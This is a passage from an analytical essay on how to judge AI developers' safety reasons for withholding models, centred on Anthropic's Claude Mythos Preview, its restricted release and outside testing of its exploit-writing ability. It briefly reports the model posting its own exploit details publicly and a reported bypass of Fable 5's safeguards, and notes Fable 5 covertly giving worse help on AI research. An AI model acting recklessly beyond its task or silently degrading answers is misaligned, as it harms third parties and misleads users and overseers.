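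The investor David Sacks objected to the regulation itself. Fortune (2026) quotes him calling the idea "a DMV for AI", a reference to the American offices that issue driving licences, and predicting long queues while China continued without the same limits. Amodei accepted that testing would have to be global to work. By September the immediate threat had passed, and Mozilla, which also signed the letter, reported in *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) that Washington had debated a ban and decided against it.

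Testing could also reveal a developer's motives, including Anthropic's. Amodei calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". Anthropic's early Claude models are much weaker than models that anyone can already download. If testing showed that these early models were harmless, safety would no longer explain why Anthropic keeps their weights closed.

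## Claude Mythos Preview: a model held back for its hacking ability

Anthropic keeps the weights of its Claude models closed but normally sells access to each new model to anyone who will pay. In April 2026 it announced its most capable model so far, Claude Mythos Preview, and let only chosen organisations use it because it was so good at breaking into computers. Sceptics suspected that Anthropic was short of the computing power to serve the model, was afraid that competitors would copy it, or wanted attention before selling shares. Nine weeks later Anthropic released a model of the same class to the public, so outsiders can compare each explanation with what the company did next.

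### What the model could do

An attacker has to find a flaw in a program and then write an *exploit*, code that uses the flaw to do something the program should prevent. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's best model until then, was good at finding flaws but nearly always failed to exploit them. Opus 4.6 turned flaws it had found in the Firefox browser into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts. When Anthropic repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, the model produced 181 working exploits.

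The Firefox test was easier than attacking a real browser. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety report it published with the model, explains that the test left out some of the browser's defences, including the sandbox that confines malicious code. Almost every successful run also relied on the same two flaws, which Mozilla had already fixed. Mythos Preview still beat the earlier models after Anthropic removed those two flaws.

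Other results involved software still in use. Carlini and colleagues describe an exploit that gave strangers full control of servers running the file-sharing service of the FreeBSD operating system. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked the model to find flaws of this severity overnight and had a working exploit the next morning. A thousand runs on another operating system, OpenBSD, cost less than $20,000, which many criminal groups could afford. Those runs produced several dozen findings as well as the 27-year-old flaw that Pumfleet cited when Cal.com closed its code.

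Anthropic hadn't trained the model specifically to hack. Carlini and colleagues attribute the ability to general improvements in coding, reasoning and working independently, the same skills customers pay for. Anthropic therefore couldn't easily remove the hacking ability without making the product worse. The same difficulty limits Moonshot's filtering of its training data.

Outsiders could check little of this in April. Anthropic said it had found thousands of serious flaws, but the software's maintainers had fixed fewer than 1% of them, so it kept the details of the rest secret. Its contractors had reviewed 198 of the reports by hand and agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of them. Anthropic extrapolated the figure of "thousands" from that sample.

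Anthropic released cryptographic hashes of some unpublished reports of flaws. A hash is a short code computed from a document. Once the document is public, anyone can recompute the hash to confirm that nobody has altered the text. Anthropic promised to publish each report within 135 days of reporting the flaw. This constrained the company a little, because a missing or weak report would have been embarrassing.

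### Who got access

Anthropic called the restricted release Project Glasswing. Its *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists eleven outside partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. Once the credits ran out, participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. That was five times the price of Opus 4.6, according to *Anthropic’s New Model, The Mythos Wolf, Glasswing and Alignment* (2026), notes on an article by the technology analyst Ben Thompson.

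Partners could use the model only for cybersecurity. Anthropic monitored their requests for signs of misuse but didn't block suspicious ones, since a defender testing a system asks for much the same things as an attacker. Protection against misuse therefore came mostly from choosing trustworthy partners.

Anthropic didn't plan to release Mythos Preview to the public, but it wanted customers to be able to use "Mythos-class models at scale" eventually. It said it first needed safeguards that could detect and block the most dangerous outputs, and it planned to try new safeguards on a less dangerous Opus model. This condition for release is better than Cal.com's hope of reopening "one day", because Anthropic said what had to change. But it gave no date and no standard for the safeguards to meet, so it could decide alone when they were good enough.

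Carlini and colleagues also wanted the delay to give defenders time to repair the most important systems before similar models became widely available. They expected such models to help defenders more than attackers in the long run, but feared that attackers might benefit first.

Anthropic's safety policy didn't require it to restrict Mythos Preview, as the company states in a footnote to the system card. Under that policy, Anthropic assessed the risks from chemical and biological weapons, misaligned models and automated AI research, and concluded that catastrophic risks remained low. The decision to restrict the model was therefore voluntary, which is slight evidence of a genuine safety concern but also makes the decision harder to check. OpenAI had defined a danger level before it tested gpt-oss, whereas Anthropic didn't announce in advance a level of hacking ability at which it would withhold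 Mythos Preview.

### What the AI Security Institute found

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced models, had no product to sell. Its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports two kinds of test, one of which used capture-the-flag challenges like those OpenAI used for gpt-oss. Mythos Preview solved 73% of the expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025.

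The other was a simulated attack on a company network, called The Last Ones. It has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimated that a human would need 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best model. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt and expected the model to do better with more.

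Mythos Preview failed a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which represents the computers that control industrial equipment. It got stuck on the ordinary office-computer part, so the failure is weak evidence of how skilled it is with industrial systems. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that AISI tested a newer version in May, which solved Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts and The Last Ones in six.

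The simulated networks had no active defenders, and the model wasn't penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them, but couldn't say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. That danger is narrower than Anthropic's announcement suggested when it warned of severe consequences for economies and national security, but it is still serious, because many hospitals, councils and small businesses have weakly defended networks.

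### AISLE's small open models

Within days of the announcement, the security startup AISLE argued that much of this ability was already available cheaply. Fort, in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, gave eight other models, most of them small or open-weight, the code containing the best-known flaws Anthropic had reported. All eight found the FreeBSD flaw, including the smallest, which uses 3.6 billion parameters at a time and cost 11 cents per million tokens. If small open models could do what Mythos Preview did, releasing it would add little risk, and Anthropic's reason for withholding it would be weak.

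But Fort had given the models the faulty function by itself, explained what it handled, and told them that one crucial value came from outside. Mythos Preview had to find the right place in a whole program. The OpenBSD flaw was harder even with the function isolated. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b explained it fully, but most of the others didn't, and Qwen3 32B wrongly classed the code as secure.

A reader then pointed out that one of the models also reported a flaw in the repaired FreeBSD code. Fort ran the repaired code through six models three times each and published the results. Three of the six reported a flaw every time, and only gpt-oss-120b was right every time. If a model reports a flaw whether or not the code is broken, its reports have a likelihood ratio of one, so its success on the broken code shows very little.

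Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) describes a test closer to Anthropic's. Semgrep, another security company, asked five models to find the flaws in an entire file, then in the faulty function alone. The results for the OpenBSD flaw show how much depends on what the model receives:

| Test | What the models received | Tries | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Mythos Preview | The whole program, which the model could run | About 1,000 | Found the flaw |
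| AISLE, eight models | The faulty function | One each | One model explained it fully |
| Semgrep, five models | The file containing the function | Eight each | None explained it fully |
| Semgrep, five models | The faulty function | Eight each | Full explanations in only a few tries |

Semgrep's test probably understates the other models' ability. It gave each one eight tries with a simple prompt, while Anthropic ran Mythos Preview about a thousand times and let it check whether suspected bugs were real. None of these groups has published a test that gave an older model the same tools and budget as Mythos Preview. AISLE and Semgrep also have products to promote. AISLE runs a bug-finding system that works with many different models, so it gains if customers believe the system matters more than the model. Semgrep found that models do better when conventional tools first narrow the search,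 which also suits its business.

Fort acknowledged that the experiments didn't show open models finding and exploiting the flaw on their own. Many people who cited the experiments were less careful. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* lists Bruce Schneier, Gary Marcus and Cal Newport among those who quoted AISLE's work. The Decoder's headline, *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles*, is much stronger than its article supports, since the article reports that the replications didn't cast doubt on the model's overall performance.

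AISLE's argument applies better to finding flaws than to exploiting them. The FreeBSD exploit had room for only about 304 bytes of the attacker's data, and the full attack needed more than 1,000, so Mythos Preview split it across 15 requests. Fort told the other models about the size limit and asked how they would get around it. Some proposed plausible alternatives, which Fort didn't test, but none proposed splitting the attack this way.

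Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reached a similar conclusion from a wider set of evidence. Epoch combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks, most of which measure exploit-writing, and put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend, with a plausible range of three to 13 months. It was less sure about the model's ability to find flaws. In May, 21 organisations recorded 262% more serious vulnerabilities than their 2025 average, but Anthropic's credits had also paid for far more searching. The maintainers of curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, tried Mythos Preview and found one minor flaw that their other AI tools had missed.

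This evidence fits the reason Anthropic's researchers gave. In *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) wrote in May that the model's exploit-writing was one of the primary motivations for the limited release. They wrote this after AISLE's criticism, but Anthropic's April announcement had already included the Firefox comparison and presented exploit-writing as the biggest change from earlier models, so the researchers don't seem to have switched to a more defensible reason in response.

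### Too little computing power

A model can be dangerous and also too expensive to sell widely. *What Anthropic’s too-dangerous-to-release AI model means for its upcoming IPO* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Richard Whaling of the security startup Charlemagne Labs, who shared Anthropic's concern about misuse but thought the company probably didn't have enough processors to serve the model at scale.

The best evidence for this comes from a draft blog post about the model that Anthropic accidentally made public in March. The Information quotes the draft as calling Mythos "very expensive" to serve, and reports that Anthropic said it would have to make the model "much more efficient before any general release". Anthropic's existing products were already becoming less reliable because its servers couldn't keep up with demand.

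The draft shows that Anthropic already had a reason besides safety not to offer Mythos to everyone before the April announcement. In April, it named safeguards as the only requirement for a wider release. *Anthropic's Capacity Pinch Cracks the Door for OpenAI* (Lee, 2026) reports that Anthropic has since said the restriction was motivated purely by safety. That claim is hard to reconcile with the draft. In the system card, Anthropic was more careful, attributing the decision "largely" to the model's hacking ability.

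A shortage of processors doesn't fully explain Glasswing, though. Companies usually deal with shortages by raising prices, limiting each customer's use, or starting a waiting list, none of which requires vetting customers or monitoring for hacking. If computing power had been the only problem, Anthropic could have sold limited access to whoever paid most.

The rule that partners use the model only for security work is more ambiguous. Apple's programmers were unlikely to attack anyone if they used Mythos Preview for ordinary coding, so fear of criminals doesn't obviously justify the rule. But it would have saved a lot of computing power. It may also have made misuse easier to spot. The system card gives another possible safety reason, which is that early versions occasionally took reckless actions to finish a task. In one case, the model posted details of its own exploit on public websites.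 But Anthropic was already using the model widely for its own work, so it evidently considered that risk manageable in some settings.

### Protection from copying and a premium product

Restricted access also makes distillation harder, and *Release tension* argues that laboratories gain from staggered releases partly for this reason. In February 2026, about two months before the Mythos announcement, Anthropic had complained about "industrial-scale" distillation by three Chinese laboratories. On 14 April, OpenAI also limited access when it announced a version of GPT-5.4 with enhanced hacking ability for vetted users only.

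The choice of partners is some evidence that preventing distillation was not the decisive motive. Google, Microsoft and Amazon were among the first to get access, and Google develops competing models. A contract can forbid these companies to train on the outputs, and they have more to lose from a lawsuit than an anonymous customer does. They also supply cloud services through which Anthropic sold the model. Still, a company determined to keep its best model away from competitors would have little reason to start with Google.

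Glasswing also brought Anthropic closer to some of the world's largest buyers of software. Paulo Shakarian, a professor at Syracuse University, told Nolan that this kind of collaboration "plays really well with the chief security officers of the world". The high price fits a premium product for large firms, but the other terms don't. Companies would probably pay most for Mythos Preview's general programming ability, and Anthropic didn't let them use it for that. It also gave away the first $100 million of usage and included open-source maintainers, who are unlikely to buy an expensive product.

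### Publicity before a share sale

Anthropic was reportedly preparing to sell shares to the public when it announced Mythos Preview, so its warning may also have been advertising. The announcement was widely believed, and both Cal.com and NHS England cited Mythos when explaining why they had closed their code. Nolan compares the decision to withhold Mythos with OpenAI's handling of GPT-2 in 2019, when Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, worked at OpenAI.

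The timing is weak evidence about Anthropic's motives, since a sincere warning would have attracted the same attention. Outside testing is better evidence, because it supported the main technical claim. AISI and Epoch AI found a real advance, though a smaller one than the most excited coverage implied. If Anthropic had only wanted publicity, it could have made vaguer claims that nobody could check.

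The credits are a weaker signal than they look. Anthropic's revenue was running at about $30 billion a year, according to Nolan, so $100 million was little more than a day's revenue, and providing the usage would have cost Anthropic less than the list price. The larger sacrifice was the income it might have earned by selling the model generally. Amodei has said that withholding it hurt the company commercially. But if Anthropic didn't have enough processors to serve those extra customers, it gave up much less than it appeared to.

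Anthropic also began selling a comparable model to the public in June, so it gave up much of the mystique of a withheld model after only nine weeks. Anthropic may have welcomed the publicity, and perhaps this influenced how dramatically it presented the model, but a desire for publicity doesn't explain the details of the restriction.

### Fable 5 and the requests it hands over

On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5, initially for selected Glasswing partners. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) explains that both use the same underlying model. When someone asks Fable 5 for certain kinds of help with hacking, biology, chemistry or distillation, it passes the request to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8.

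This split is the best available test of the rival explanations. Two versions of one model should cost about the same to run, so a shortage of processors can't easily explain why Anthropic offered one to everybody and restricted the other. The wish for a premium product can't explain why it sold most of the model's abilities to the public. *Behold Mythos!* reports that Fable 5 cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, 60% less than Mythos Preview. The abilities Anthropic continued to withhold were mostly the ones it had called dangerous.

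The lower price also suggests that Anthropic had partly solved the efficiency problem described in its leaked draft. Between April and June it had developed safeguards and probably made the model cheaper to serve, so the release date can't show which of the two it had been waiting for.

The limits on hacking requests clearly serve safety, and they cost Anthropic some business. Dianne Penn, the company's head of product management for research, told Axios that Anthropic was being "deliberately more conservative" at launch, so some legitimate security and scientific work would also go to Opus 4.8. Customers doing that work get worse answers and may try a competitor.

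The same is true of biology and chemistry. Anthropic sells to scientists and gains little by giving them a weaker model. In April it had judged, with great uncertainty, that catastrophic risk from new chemical and biological weapons would remain low even if Mythos Preview were generally available. The June limits look cautious given that judgement, so they are unlikely to have been a commercial decision presented as a safety measure.

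Distillation is different because competitors are the people most likely to attempt it. Limiting it has a safety justification, since someone who copies Fable 5's abilities into another model can leave out its safeguards. But the limit also protects Anthropic's lead when the copied ability is harmless, such as writing better office software. A limit designed purely for safety could focus on outputs that teach dangerous skills. Anthropic did disclose the restriction, but by listing distillation with biology and hacking, it made a partly commercial restriction look like a safety measure.

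Anthropic was less open about a fifth limit. Fable 5 initially gave worse help with building highly capable AI without telling the user. *Behold Mythos!* quotes Dean W. Ball, who called this "shockingly hostile". Anthropic quickly changed this so that the model would refuse such requests or pass them to a weaker model, and would tell the user either way.

A company that fears AI systems will speed up their own development has a safety reason to limit this kind of help. It also has a commercial reason, because the people asking are often building competing models. Secrecy might stop a determined user from looking for a way around the limit, but it would also leave honest researchers with bad results they had no reason to distrust. Anthropic could drop the secrecy within days and keep the limit, so the secrecy can't have been essential to safety.

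### The reported bypass and the government's order

People apparently found a way around Fable 5's safeguards soon after the release, according to Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower*, which also accepts that the model was better at hacking and that Anthropic's cautious introduction was justified. Anthropic then had a dispute with the US government. Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* records that access to both models stopped on 12 June, three days after launch, following a US export-control directive. Anthropic said it was working to restore access.

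Stratechery describes the sequence of events as unclear, so the bypass may not have caused the order. The suspension provides almost no evidence about Anthropic's motives because the government ordered it. The same is true of OpenAI's limits on GPT-5.6, which the government requested. Anthropic's behaviour up to 9 June is much more informative about its motives.

The bypass matters more, because working safeguards were Anthropic's condition for a wider release. Getting one forbidden answer is easier than getting reliable help with a whole attack, so a reported bypass doesn't show that the safeguards were useless. But by then, protection against misuse depended mostly on them. For any flaw Anthropic reported on the day it announced Mythos Preview, its own deadline for publishing the details was 20 August. Fable 5 came out more than ten weeks earlier, when some of the flaws found in April could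 still have been unrepaired.

Anthropic may have honestly overestimated its safeguards. It may also have accepted more risk in June because competitors were catching up and it could now afford to serve the model. In its April announcement, Anthropic did not specify how well the safeguards had to work, so nobody can check whether it lowered the standard.

### Whether later events bore out the warning

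In April Anthropic correctly predicted that it would "not be long" before similar abilities spread. Both Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 exceeded AISI's forecast for hacking ability, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*. That forecast already assumed that the length of task models could handle would double every 4.7 months.

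Some sceptics pointed out that GPT-5.5 had matched Mythos Preview on several benchmarks and that its launch hadn't led to a catastrophe. Epoch AI found that some of those tests had used an early version of Mythos Preview, weaker than the one partners received in April, and that others were too easy to show a difference between the models. On newer and harder tests, Mythos Preview was much better at writing exploits than GPT-5.5.

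The absence of a catastrophe is weak evidence also because Anthropic warned about what could happen if anyone could use such a model without adequate safeguards, and then prevented such use. OpenAI later published GPT-2's weights, but Anthropic hasn't published those of Mythos Preview, so the most alarming part of its warning remains untested.

Open-weight models will provide a better test when they catch up. AISI found that DeepSeek's V4-Pro was roughly as good at hacking as Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released five months earlier. In 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. AISI cautioned that this didn't show how quickly open models would match the more recent jump by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. If the gap stays near five months, the benefit of Glasswing depends heavily on how fast defenders fix their software.

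Anthropic has widened access while keeping some restrictions. In October it expanded its Cyber Verification Program, through which security professionals can apply for models with fewer blocks. The program has three levels of access, and Glasswing's members move to the one called Specialized Access. Applicants qualify by the security work they do rather than by being large customers, which further weakens the premium-product explanation. Anthropic still warns on its *Claude Mythos 5.2* page that general release of models as capable as Mythos Preview carries risks.

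### The explanations that fit the record

Publicity can't be the whole explanation, because outside testers found that the danger was real. A plan to sell a luxury product to large firms doesn't fit either, since Anthropic barred those firms from the most valuable uses and then sold a similar model to everyone for less. Fear of distillation probably played some part, given the limits on Fable 5, but it doesn't explain why Google got access in April and the public in June.

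Safety and a shortage of computing power both remain plausible reasons for withholding the model. The leaked draft suggests that Anthropic would have delayed a general release in April even if the model had been harmless. But Anthropic limited access to vetted partners, monitored for hacking and focused on repairing critical software, which suggests that it would also have held the model back if it had had processors to spare. If both are true, either reason would have been enough, and Anthropic's claim to have acted purely for safety is too strong even though its fear was genuine.

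The case that safety was the decisive motive is much stronger for the restriction on Mythos 5. By then Anthropic was willing to sell the same underlying model to the public, and it held back mainly the version that would help with dangerous requests. The limits on distillation and AI research are the exception, because they protect Anthropic's business at least as directly as they protect anyone from harm.

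Anthropic's internal forecasts from March could resolve much of the remaining doubt about why it held the model back. If they show that Anthropic had enough processors for a general launch in April and cancelled it after the hacking tests, safety was the deciding reason from the start. If a general launch was impossible before June anyway, the tests changed who could use Mythos Preview in the meantime, but not when the public got a model like it.

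## Tests for a safety reason, drawn from the cases

The most useful evidence about Claude Mythos Preview came from comparing the details of the restriction with what Anthropic would have done under each possible motive. The other cases allow the same comparison, and together they suggest eight questions to ask about any stated safety reason. The questions about the harm and the remedy mainly help to judge whether withholding was justified, while those about what the developer did, gave up and admitted are more useful for judging its motive. A bad answer is often more informative than a good one, because a company with a commercial motive can easily give many of the good answers.

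### 1. Is the harm specific?

A developer should be able to say who would misuse the model or code, what release would add to their abilities, and how harm would follow. Staff who really fear an attack have usually worked this out, because they need it to decide what to withhold. A company looking for an excuse can cite "security" without giving any of these details.

Meta's explanation for closing Muse Wonder, "security and performance", went little further. Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI's researchers described the attacker they feared in much more detail, including a budget of at least $1 million. A good description also covers how attackers help one another. Tse and colleagues distinguish ordinary users, who rely on published tricks for evading safeguards, from skilled developers, professional teams and attackers with resources like the developer's. A professional team can strip out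 a model's safeguards and publish the result for ordinary users to download, so a developer that considers only what ordinary users could do alone will underestimate the danger.

Vagueness can also come from haste. NHS England had no sales to protect, yet it never explained how publishing its statistical code could hurt anybody. Anthropic had a good reason to withhold details in April, because most of the flaws it had found were still unfixed. A vague answer is more suspicious when the developer has had months to clarify it and could do so safely.

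### 2. Would withholding reduce the harm?

Withholding a model or code does little to prevent misuse if attackers already have a copy or an equally good substitute. A developer worried about misuse should then see little reason to keep withholding it, while one protecting its sales may continue for as long as customers pay.

Asking whether withholding a model would deny attackers much was most useful for gpt-oss. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) notes that the larger gpt-oss model scored only 1.2 percentage points below a leading closed OpenAI model on a test of practical biology knowledge. DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K2, which anyone could download, did about as well. Keeping gpt-oss closed would have denied attackers very little, and OpenAI released it.

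General comparisons of ability can mislead, though. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that an open DeepSeek model beat Anthropic's closed model Opus 4 on general benchmarks, even though Anthropic had flagged Opus 4 as a possible aid to biological, chemical and nuclear weapons. But the paper acknowledges that the benchmarks didn't match the risks Anthropic was measuring. The result therefore doesn't show that Anthropic's caution was pointless, since the DeepSeek model may have been better overall and still less useful to someone building a weapon.

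Developers also point to substitutes when it suits them. The startup AISLE did so in April to play down Mythos Preview. In June, when the US government suspended Fable 5 over a reported bypass, Anthropic itself replied that other public models could find the same minor flaws without a bypass, according to Stratechery. Anthropic may be right, but outsiders should check any substitute that a developer chooses for its own defence.

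Withholding also has to compare well with other remedies. Tse and colleagues cite studies in which models trained from the start on filtered data resisted harmful retraining far better than models given safeguards afterwards. These results are more encouraging than OpenAI's experience of filtering data for gpt-oss, although a user can still supply the missing information later. A developer that hasn't tried filtering has a weaker case that only closed weights are safe enough.

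### 3. Does the restriction cover what is dangerous, and no more?

A restriction should mostly affect dangerous users if it is meant for safety, or competitors if it is meant for profit. AlphaFold 3 is the clearest case. Google DeepMind barred drug companies from using the server, but the server's daily quota was large enough for a dangerous user working on a single virus.

The evidence on Fable 5 is more mixed. Its limits on hacking and biology match the danger, but its limit on help with building advanced AI largely affects competitors. In safety documentation quoted by Stratechery, Anthropic estimated that this limit would affect about 0.03% of traffic and noted that its terms already prohibited customers from using Claude to develop competing models.

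Anthropic also began keeping all Fable 5 data for 30 days, even for business customers to whom it had promised to keep none. It said it needed the data to prevent people from bypassing the safeguards, and promised not to train on it. Stratechery objects that nothing guaranteed the promise not to train, and suggests that Anthropic could have stored the data with a third party. That would have served the same safety purpose without tempting Anthropic to use the data commercially.

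An overly broad restriction suggests a commercial motive only if the excess helps the business. NHS England gained no customers by closing technical standards along with everything else. Frightened organisations may close everything because sorting out the dangerous parts takes time, so excessive breadth is stronger evidence after six months than in the first week.

### 4. What does the developer give up, and who still gets access?

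A company that cares only about profit won't knowingly accept a lasting loss for safety. Anthropic accepted some loss with Fable 5, whose limits also affect legitimate customers.

Anthropic's choice of partners is also evidence about its motive. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced on 2 June that about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries would get access to Mythos Preview, including some in power, water and healthcare. Anthropic estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Choosing partners by the damage an attack would do fits a safety motive better than selling to the highest bidder would, though large infrastructure companies are also good customers.

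The size of a gift can be misleading evidence of a developer's motive. Anthropic's usage credits, for example, were small relative to its revenue. A developer can also have a genuine safety reason without sacrificing anything. Safety was probably the deciding reason OpenAI withheld GPT-2, even though it had no sales to lose by doing so.

### 5. Does the decision fit earlier promises and similar products?

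If a developer fears a particular danger, it should be equally careful with every product that poses that danger. Google DeepMind withheld more of AlphaFold 3 than of AlphaMissense, even though it claimed less danger from AlphaFold 3.

Outsiders often lack the records to make such comparisons. Özcan and colleagues note that Meta released the weights of Llama 4 without publishing an assessment under its own safety framework. The framework didn't require Meta to publish one. So nobody outside Meta can tell whether Muse Wonder is more dangerous than Llama 4 by the standard Meta used for that release.

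Some inconsistency is reasonable. Models have become much better at hacking since 2024, so a developer that published everything then and withholds its best model now may be responding to that change. Elastic wrote in 2018 that "nothing changes" for its Apache-licensed code, and Redis promised that its core would always keep its licence. Both companies later broke these promises. This shows that such promises are unreliable, but it doesn't show that the reasons the companies gave later were false.

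### 6. Is there an exit condition, and did the developer keep it?

Withholding a model or code for safety loses the developer users or income, so it has a reason to say when it will stop, while a developer that profits from withholding would rather not commit itself.

Elastic's case shows why it helps to check what happens after the original complaint is resolved. One of Elastic's complaints in 2021 was confusion over its trademark. It announced in February 2022 that it had settled its trademark lawsuit with Amazon, but it didn't offer an open-source licence again until August 2024. Some confusion may have lingered, since Elastic said even then that the confusion was only mostly resolved. But a wish to keep Amazon away from Elastic's new code would explain the delay at least as well.

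Anthropic made better safeguards its condition for releasing models like Mythos Preview more widely. On 2 June it wrote that the safeguards had to be highly robust, and that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built such safeguards. It released Fable 5 seven days later. Axios reports that the model had gone through outside adversarial testing, so Anthropic was probably already preparing the release when it wrote this. It may still have been looking for safeguards precise enough to let defenders use the model while stopping attackers, and then settled for sending risky requests to a weaker model. Because Anthropic had set no standard in advance, outsiders can't tell whether this is what happened.

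An exit condition can also be weak evidence of a safety reason if the developer gives up little by meeting it. HashiCorp's licence lifts its restrictions on each version of Terraform after four years, when competitors have little use for it. The Chinese developer Z.AI's release of GLM-5.3 is a better example. Tse and colleagues report that Z.AI cited the risk of misuse and let vetted security partners test the model first. It then offered hosted access, and published the weights once its safety evaluations were complete. Z.AI staff helped write that account, but anyone can check that the weights were published.

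### 7. Has anyone independent confirmed the danger?

Outside testers are unlikely to find a danger that a developer has invented. The best example is the testing of Mythos Preview by Britain's AI Security Institute, because the institute had nothing to sell and gave other companies' models the same tests. *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model*, from The Decoder, reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also exceeded the institute's forecast, even after the institute raised that forecast in February. That result makes the danger more credible but suggests that Anthropic could not contain it for long by withholding one model.

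An informed opinion is weaker evidence than a test. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, thought the risks were credible and the restriction reasonable, but he wasn't one of the partners with access to the model.

Even good tests reveal little about motive by themselves, and they may confirm a risk without confirming that withholding code reduces it. Gecko Security showed that Cal.com had serious flaws, but that doesn't show that closed code would have protected it. WhyOps, a blog, reports that the day before the closure, Cal.com published a guest post by the head of Hex Security about AI finding flaws faster than teams can fix them. Because the post appeared on Cal.com's own site, it is hardly independent confirmation.

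### 8. Does the developer admit its other motives?

Withholding a model or code usually brings some commercial benefit. A developer that admits this makes the rest of its account easier to trust, and may also reveal its main motive. Ilya Sutskever said that competition mattered more than safety in OpenAI's secrecy about GPT-4, and his statement is the strongest known evidence of the motive for that decision.

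If a developer is found to have concealed another motive, people should trust its explanation less, but the stated reason may still be genuine. The leaked March draft about Mythos, which The Decoder also quotes, mentioned a cost problem that Anthropic left out in April. Fortune (2026) reports that the same draft warned of serious cybersecurity risks and said Anthropic wanted "to act with extra caution", so both concerns existed before anyone questioned the restriction. But Anthropic had apparently written the draft for publication, which makes it weaker evidence than a private memo.

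### The cases compared

In this table, "unknown" means the answer isn't in the public record. Nobody restricted the four relicensed programs for safety, so for them "harm" means the commercial harm the company complained about. Moonshot isn't included because it published its model's weights.

| Case | Specific harm? | Withholding reduces it? | Covers only the danger? | Sacrifice? | Fits earlier conduct? | Exit condition? | Independent confirmation? | Other motives admitted? |
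|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MongoDB, 2018 | Yes | Partly: Amazon built a compatible service | Mostly | Unknown | Unknown | None | Unknown | Yes |
| Elasticsearch, 2021 | Yes | Partly: Amazon forked it | No: also bound Elastic's partners | Little | No: broke a promise | None stated; reopened 2024 | Partly: staff wrote most code | Yes |
| Terraform, 2023 | Partly: unnamed vendors | Partly: rivals forked it | Mostly, after rewording | Little | Poorly: had praised open source | Four years per version | Partly: staff wrote most code | Yes |
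| Redis, 2024 | Yes | Partly: rivals forked it | No: barred contributors too | Lost outside contributors | No: broke a promise | None stated; reopened 2025 | No: outsiders made over half the commits | Yes |
| Cal.com, 2026 | Partly | Partly: old copies remain | No: whole product | Unknown | No: five years open | Only a hope | Flaws yes, remedy no | No |
| NHS England, 2026 | Partly | Little for old code | No: included standards | Outside scrutiny | No: reversed its policy | Only "temporarily" | Flaws yes, remedy no | Not publicly |
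| GPT-2, 2019 | Partly | Until others replicated it | Mostly | Little: no product | Yes: 2018 charter | Stated in stages and kept | Partly: misuse was possible | Partly: setting a precedent |
| GPT-3, 2020 | Partly | Yes: OpenAI could ban abusers | Partly | None: sold access | Partly | For the waiting list only | Unknown | Yes |
| GPT-4 details, 2023 | No | Unknown | No: hid size and hardware | None visible | No: founders promised openness | None | Unknown | Yes |
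| o1's reasoning, 2024 | Partly | Unknown | No: hid it from developers too | Unknown | Unknown | None | Unknown | Yes |
| gpt-oss delay, July 2025 | Yes | Slightly: similar models were out | Yes | Small: three weeks | Yes: own safety policy | Testing, then release | No: tests found low risk | Unknown |
| AlphaFold 3, 2024 | No: called the risk small | Little | No: barred drug companies | Little | No: AlphaFold 2 was open | Promised after protests; kept for academics | No | Yes |
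| Muse Wonder, 2026 | No | Unknown | Unknown | None visible | No: Llama was open | None | Unknown | Partly |
| Qwen4-Max, 2026 | None stated | Unknown | Unknown | None visible | Mixed | None | Unknown | Gave no reason |
| Mythos Preview, 2026 | Yes | Yes, for some months | Partly: barred all other work | Unclear: short of processors | Yes: had delayed its first chatbot | Safeguards, but no standard | Yes | No |
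| Fable 5 limits, 2026 | Yes | Partly: reported bypass | Except distillation and AI research | Some legitimate customers | Yes | None dated | Yes, for hacking | Partly |

The developers most open about commercial motives were generally those whose decisions depended on them. An admission is therefore strong evidence of a commercial motive, but silence is much weaker evidence of a safety motive. The answers also overlap, because a developer that hasn't specified the harm can hardly show that its restriction covers only what is dangerous. Two bad answers may therefore reflect the same problem, which shouldn't be counted twice.

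### What doesn't carry over from software to AI

When a company relicenses a program, users can fork it. Forks were once very rare, and Foster cites a study that found only 13 before 1998. But a fork can replace the original, as X.Org did after the display software XFree86 changed its licence in 2004.

Outsiders can't fork a model whose weights were never public, so they have to *replicate* it by training a new model with similar abilities. Two students did this for GPT-2, but only a few companies can afford to replicate the best models of 2026. Anthropic predicted in June that many other AI companies would have models like Mythos within six to twelve months.

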